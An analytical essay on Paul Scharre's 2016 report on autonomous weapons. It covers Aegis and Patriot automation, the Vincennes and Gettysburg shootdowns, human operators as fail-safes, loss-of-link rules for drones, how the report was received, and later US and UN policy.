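### How Aegis crews limit automatic fire

Scharre compared Patriot with Aegis in *Army of None* (2018), after visiting the US Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. His 2016 report does not discuss Aegis. Aegis is the computer system that connects the radars and weapons of more than 80 of the Navy's warships, and it has four settings for firing at a target.

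| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the objects that the radar detects | Carry out each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets its criteria | Nothing, but can intervene |

A crew can combine these settings, for example by keeping a human in the loop against aircraft but using Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. Officers and senior sailors start writing the rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine", months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain can activate them or give the officer on watch written permission to do so. When the ship arrives, the crew tests whether anything in the area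 would trigger the rules by mistake, keeping a physical key in the "off" position to cut the power needed to launch any weapon.

Scharre watched a crew demonstrate each setting against simulated targets. A manual shot took less than a minute, and an Auto-Special shot took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the key stayed off until the captain ordered the shot, and an officer turned it off again as soon as the missile had launched. The crew also showed they could destroy a missile in flight.

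Scharre sees the most fundamental difference between Aegis and Patriot as whose intentions the automation carries out. An Aegis captain chooses the rules for a particular mission, while a Patriot crew in 2003 could choose only among a few modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot inherited the mode but had to operate in skies crowded with friendly aircraft. The captain who showed Scharre the Aegis system had 18 years of experience when he took command of his ship, while the lieutenant at the Patriot console was new.

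An Aegis ship in Auto-Special with its key off is in much the same state as the Patriot batteries of 2 April, which were in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. In both cases, one human action allows the computer to fire. The Aegis officers knew that turning the key would launch a missile, but the Patriot officer thought that "ready" meant only that the launchers were prepared to fire. This suggests that the hardware matters less than the operators' understanding of it. The comparison supports Scharre's emphasis on training and culture, though his evidence comes largely from a demonstration by the Navy's own instructors.

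Such caution can also be dangerous. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) imagines an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef with its Aegis key off. When supersonic missiles appear, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. Montgomery, a Navy commander, uses this fictional case to argue that policymakers who insist on human judgment have outdated assumptions about how much time a crew will have. Scharre accepts that automatic fire is sometimes necessary. The captain he describes would turn it on when he expected a fight, which does not help in a surprise attack.

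### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing.

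Scharre argues that the Army's Patriot crews trusted automation too much, whereas more automation might have helped the Vincennes, since a system following well-written rules should not have fired on an airliner that was identifying itself on a commercial route. He credits the Navy with learning from the disaster, and wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened in almost 30 years.

That changed on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. In an investigation released in December 2025, the Navy blamed too little joint training by the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, poor cohesion within the group, and a failure by people on board to challenge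 the mistake forcefully.

A single shootdown makes Aegis's decades of safe operation weaker evidence of its safety, though it does not erase them. Scharre's argument about Patriot is that rare errors appear when a system meets enough friendly aircraft in combat. By that reasoning, years in which Aegis crews hardly ever fired in combat are a poor guide to how they would perform in a long air-defence campaign. The Navy entered such a campaign in the Red Sea in late 2023, and the Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft within about 14 months. The faults that investigators found were in training and teamwork, both of which Scharre had praised in the Aegis community.

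### Mistakes built in years earlier

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks normal accident theory and the high-reliability school focus too much on what happens once a military has a system in service. He traces many accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials first fix the requirements, then a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will use it can comment only near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive.

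The Vincennes is one of his cases. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems, pushed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The display left this out, so during the battle the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves. Aegis may also have confused them by giving the airliner a new track number and reassigning its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have been told, correctly, that the aircraft was descending. The 153-page official report doesn't mention RCA.

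Patriot fits the argument too. Its trouble telling friend from foe had appeared in training exercises, and operational tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding also describes a Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error in its software let an Iraqi missile hit a US barracks, killing 28 soldiers. Specialists already knew of the error and had written a fix, but had not made it a priority. Accidents like these were foreseeable, but Ding concedes that the false track behind the F/A-18's loss fits Perrow's theory better, because it came from an interaction between radars that developers would have struggled to predict.

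Ding contrasts these systems with software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users, and when it began to fail under the load, they repaired it within 12 hours. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one mission and a planning tool rather than a weapon. Aegis is a problem for the theory, because it was developed with the same waterfall method but had far fewer known accidents after 1988 than one would expect from the theory alone. The crews' habits, or their lack of combat, must explain part of that record. Ding's account is strongest on why known faults remained in service. It also strengthens Scharre's case in one respect, because an operator can't be much of a safeguard when the display hides necessary information.

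Investigators of the Patriot and Aegis incidents could examine rules that people had written, an advantage that future investigators may lack. The British inquiry could identify the criteria that matched the Tornado and conclude that they were too broad. If a neural network had made the same mistake, investigators could replay the radar data and reproduce it, but they might find no particular rule to blame, and retraining the network could remove this error while introducing others. Even with written rules, investigators could not always find the cause, and the Army was left uncertain about the F/A-18. The Patriot and Aegis records are therefore a better guide to how crews behave around automation than to how often a learned system would fail or how quickly anyone could correct it.

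## The human operator as a safeguard, and how the report was received

Scharre expects some failures to get past any amount of testing, so he wants to limit the damage they do. He would keep a person involved in each attack where possible, but only for the parts that people do well. He distinguishes three roles, all of which one person can fill. An *essential operator* does work, such as steering, that the weapon needs to hit its target. A *moral agent* judges whether the attack is worth the harm it may cause. A *fail-safe* stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the circumstances change. Scharre would let machines take over the essential operator's work, which they increasingly do better, and keep people as moral agents and fail-safes.

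He illustrates all three roles with an incident from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E crews went to attack an early-warning radar in Serbia. One crew launched a weapon that an officer in the aircraft steered using the picture from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed steering, but Scharre points out that the crew could still have spared the church if they had been able to watch the target and abort the strike, and had enough time to do so.

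### A gun crew and a missile warning

Scharre's model for dividing work between people and machines is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a gun system that protects American bases. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its software blocks fire around any friendly aircraft. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre thinks the system could in theory do all this safely by itself, but he values the person as a circuit breaker. In Perrow's terms, the separate decision before each shot loosens the coupling, so one mistake does not lead automatically to the next.

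This description of the crew's job comes from a single operator, quoted in an article that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Scharre gives no figures for how often crews refused a shot that the software had cleared, so we can't tell how many mistakes they prevented.

A human operator can also wrongly refuse real targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which ten are false. An operator who refuses nine of the ten false targets, but also 2% of the 990 real ones, prevents nine bad shots and lets about 20 real rounds through. The check is worthwhile if the bad shots would have hit helicopters full of soldiers and the rounds land in empty fields, but not if the rounds land on barracks.

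Scharre's most famous example of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the warning false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

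Scharre concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, since his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. Petrov also had some minutes to think. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observe that people could double-check Cold War false alarms because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. In 1980 a faulty computer chip led American commanders to tell the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. He was about to inform President Carter when the warning centre realised the alarm was false. These cases are good evidence for human judgment when people have time and know something the machine does not take into account, but they are much weaker evidence about a C-RAM operator, who has only seconds.

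### When the weapon can't ask

A person can approve a shot only if they can communicate with the weapon, but enemies jam radio links, and communication under water is difficult. Scharre describes three rules that an uninhabited vehicle could follow when it loses contact with its controllers.

| Rule | Targets that people approved earlier | Lethal self-defence | New targets it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
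| Fail-safe | May attack | No, only jamming or other non-lethal measures | May not attack |
| Fail-dangerous | May attack | Yes, if limited and proportionate | May not attack |
| Fail-deadly | May attack | Yes | May attack |

Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous rule might be justified, though he acknowledges that the vehicle would technically be fully autonomous when it defended itself. The rule would not remove the danger of a drone starting a war. A drone patrolling disputed waters could mistake a radar lock or a near collision for an attack and fire the first shot while still following the rule.

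Scharre considers the fail-deadly rule harder to justify, because jamming seldom cuts off all communication. Capable militaries have links that resist jamming, although these have a short range and carry little data. A person in a nearby aircraft could use one to approve targets for drones flying ahead. But the link might carry only a symbol and a set of coordinates, which is too little information for a real decision.

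Some designers might deliberately cut the link to keep hackers out. Scharre calls this "a strange choice" because malicious software could still get in during maintenance, for instance from a USB drive, and the owners would have given up their way to regain control.

### What Scharre would allow

Scharre accepts that some defensive weapons need to fire without a person approving every shot, because a large salvo of missiles or rockets could overwhelm the people giving approval. At least 30 countries have such weapons, which operate under human supervision. They defend bases and vehicles with people in them, and they fire at objects or enemy vehicles, not at individual people. Their crews can also disable them by hand. Someone supervising a weapon from far away has to rely on software, and a hack or fault that makes the weapon attack the wrong targets might also disable that software.

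Scharre is unsure that militaries need fully autonomous offensive weapons, and calls their usefulness against people "questionable, at best". Attackers on foot are slow enough for a defender to approve each shot. He also expected jamming mostly where the important targets would be radars, missile launchers and aircraft. The war in Ukraine has since undermined that argument, because both sides jam heavily along a front where small drones attack individual soldiers. A military in that position has reason to want a drone that can finish its attack after losing its communications link. A person could still choose the target before the link fails, which would keep the drone semi-autonomous.

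Scharre doubts that good procedures alone would make the more dangerous autonomous weapons safe. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons without its crew knowing, and nobody noticed until the next day. An autonomous weapon would almost certainly be less destructive than a nuclear one, but he thinks militaries might therefore not bother with special precautions, which could make the problem worse. He also expects autonomous weapons to spread to governments that care less about safety.

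Scharre's report asks governments to be more open about their policies and to agree on common norms, or "rules of the road", as they have for nuclear weapons and missile defences. It does not call for a ban. Scharre admits that a country fighting for its existence may logically accept more risk than others, which would give it the most reason to break the rules.

### Can people do the job?

Scharre used chess as evidence in favor of human-machine teams. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who began promoting "advanced chess" a year later. In this form of the game, a person and one or more programs play as a team. The programs check for blunders, while the person directs their search and makes the final choice. Scharre wrote that such teams, also called centaurs, were the best players in the world.

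Scharre limits the claim in a footnote. When a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person already added nothing and might introduce errors. Scharre expected this time limit to lengthen until people added nothing however long they had. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose 2013 blog post was Scharre's source, had warned in the post's title that that point might be near. Chess programs have since become much stronger. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to see what the person contributes.

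Chess is not a good test of a fail-safe, because its rules do not change and a program cannot misidentify a piece the way a weapon can misidentify an airliner. A team's results also measure how well it usually plays, whereas a fail-safe matters in rare situations that nobody planned for. So although the decline of centaur chess removes one of Scharre's reasons for expecting human-machine teams to perform better, it doesn't refute his case for human operators. His footnote compares fast chess with missile defence, where he accepts that people may be too slow to help.

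Hawley, whom Scharre thanks for comments on the report, raised a more serious problem in January 2017. After 35 years of work with Patriot, he concluded that people are very poor at supervising automation. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and when something does, they need time to understand it. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely control the system also lose the skill to do so, and simulators cannot easily prepare them for extreme situations. More automation may therefore require more training. Hawley wrote that with a poorly trained crew, an automated weapon becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

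The law had required "positive human control" of American air defences for roughly 20 years. In Hawley's experience, nobody had clearly defined the term, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's output. But it did not lengthen their training much, and crews still made similar mistakes in unscripted tests.

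This criticism applies most directly to supervised weapons, which keep firing if nobody pays attention. A semi-autonomous weapon fires only after the operator approves, although the operator may start approving out of habit. Scharre had seen this danger. In *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, a New York Times article published the day before the report came out, Markoff (2016) quotes him as saying that "having a person in the loop is not enough" and that the person "has to be actively engaged". The report likewise calls for training and a culture in which operators feel responsible.

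Scharre and Hawley agree on what a good operator needs, but Hawley's account gives less reason to expect that armies will provide it. Hawley still thinks highly automated air defence is necessary against large missile attacks, and he warns that crews who trust the system too little can also cause harm by interfering with it. In both men's accounts, the human safeguard is weakest in the situation where they most readily accept automatic fire.

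### In the press and among campaigners

Markoff reported most of the argument accurately, including Scharre's warning that such weapons "could be" uncontrollable. But he repeated the chess claim without the footnote's caveat. He also wrote that these machines *will* make mistakes that people would presumably avoid, while Scharre had written that they may. He described fully autonomous weapons as beginning to appear, citing a South Korean sentry gun and an Israeli drone that attacks radars, whereas Scharre had said such weapons generally did not exist.

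Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*, which credits the Times, went further, changing "could be" to "would likely be". It gave Scharre's answer as "to always keep humans 'in the loop'", which omits the supervised defences he accepts and the limited self-defence he considers. It also described a semi-autonomous weapon as one that a person monitors and can switch off, but Scharre classes such a weapon as supervised.

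The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, hosts Scharre's report on its website. The report is useful to campaigners because it gives a military reason to avoid these weapons, but hosting it does not mean the campaign agrees with its recommendations.

That December, Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, published *Making the Case* (2016), which does not cite the report in any of its 171 notes. Two notes cite earlier work by Scharre. One cites a 2014 blog post as a source for one of the narrow situations in which people had defended autonomous weapons. The other cites a 2015 paper he wrote with Horowitz, in connection with the view that human control at the design and deployment stages could be enough. Human Rights Watch rejects both positions.

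Human Rights Watch's argument still challenges Scharre's preference for norms. Supporters of cluster bombs had said that armies could use them lawfully against military targets in empty deserts, but armies then used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch concludes that an army that owns a weapon rarely limits its use to the safe cases, and that voluntary rules will not restrain it under the pressure of war. The two sides are closer on missile defence than they seem. Human Rights Watch considers simpler "automatic" systems adequate there, so its ban might still allow most of the supervised defences that Scharre accepts.

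### Researchers and the military

Altmann and Sauer cite Scharre's report for the danger that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives militaries a reason to keep people as fail-safes. They also cite it on attacks by large numbers of weapons at once. But they doubt that the danger will be reason enough to keep people in that role if a rival moves first. In March 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, and would delegate authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

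For this reason Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban. They argue that a voluntary code of conduct would not prevent an arms race or make a crisis less dangerous. A ban would be hard to verify, since an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely controlled one by a single software setting, which a government could change back after an inspection. They suggest that each weapon carry a recorder for its sensor data and its operators' commands. A country suspected of a violation would have to produce the records. These might show that someone pressed a button before each attack, but it would be harder to tell from them whether that person had considered the decision.

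Some military writing from these years shares Scharre's worries. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, warns of hacking, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on friendly forces. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, was an analyst for the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American military officers. Neither his text nor his 18 notes mention Scharre, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Hall's answer also differs from Scharre's. He relies mainly on the Pentagon's existing safety reviews, which begin before a weapon enters development and continue throughout its life. Such reviews can remove many faults, but Scharre's argument concerns the faults that remain. Hall also lists C-RAM as an autonomous system, while Scharre uses it as his model of a weapon with a human in the loop, because it does not fire until a person presses a button. If Pentagon analysts classify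 the same weapon differently, common international norms will need very careful definitions.

The most substantial alternative to Scharre's view of control came from CNA, which argued in a 2018 study that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook how militaries use force. CNA wrote that there is "no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon", in the sense that the soldier who pulls the trigger is only the last of many people who shape an attack. Commanders set its purpose, planners choose the forces and weapons, lawyers and politicians set limits, and others test the equipment and train the crews.

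CNA cites Afghanistan as evidence. When General Stanley McChrystal commanded the international force there, he made protecting civilians a priority. Planners looked for alternatives to artillery and air strikes, such as placing snipers in advance, and intelligence units spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. CNA attributes this largely to making decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make in the heat of the moment.

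This is a good objection to the view that safety depends only on the final decision to fire, but earlier decisions can only supplement a human fail-safe, not fully replace it. Planning can keep a weapon away from civilians and limit the damage it can do, but it can't stop a weapon that has already gone wrong. The soldiers in Afghanistan could still hold their fire if a plan turned out to be mistaken, which a fully autonomous weapon with a faulty seeker would not do.

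CNA partly concedes this by listing the absence of a human who could override the system among the risks that testing must address, along with lost communications and unpredictable software. Its discussion of common fears does not name Scharre, and most of the fears it covers differ from his: superintelligent machines, illegality, lack of accountability, and the inability to tell soldiers from civilians. It reads more as a rival account of control than as a reply to his report.

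### Official policy since the report

The US Department of Defense issued a new version of Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. It does not require a human in the loop, but weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure. The 2012 version required a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it could not finish its attacks in the intended time. The new version extends this rule to the intended area, which addresses one of the factors in what Scharre calls damage potential.

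American policy requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or very large attacks are exempt if they fire at objects, not people. The 2023 directive added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. This policy is close to what Scharre would allow. But much of it dates from the 2012 directive, which he helped write, and the 2023 text does not cite his report, so the similarity is not evidence that the report changed American policy.

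Governments at the United Nations have spent years working on the common rules that Scharre asked for. Altmann and Sauer counted 19 governments in favour of a ban in 2017. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks on the weapons. By then, a group of government experts had a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement, binding or not, and to report to a treaty review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement.
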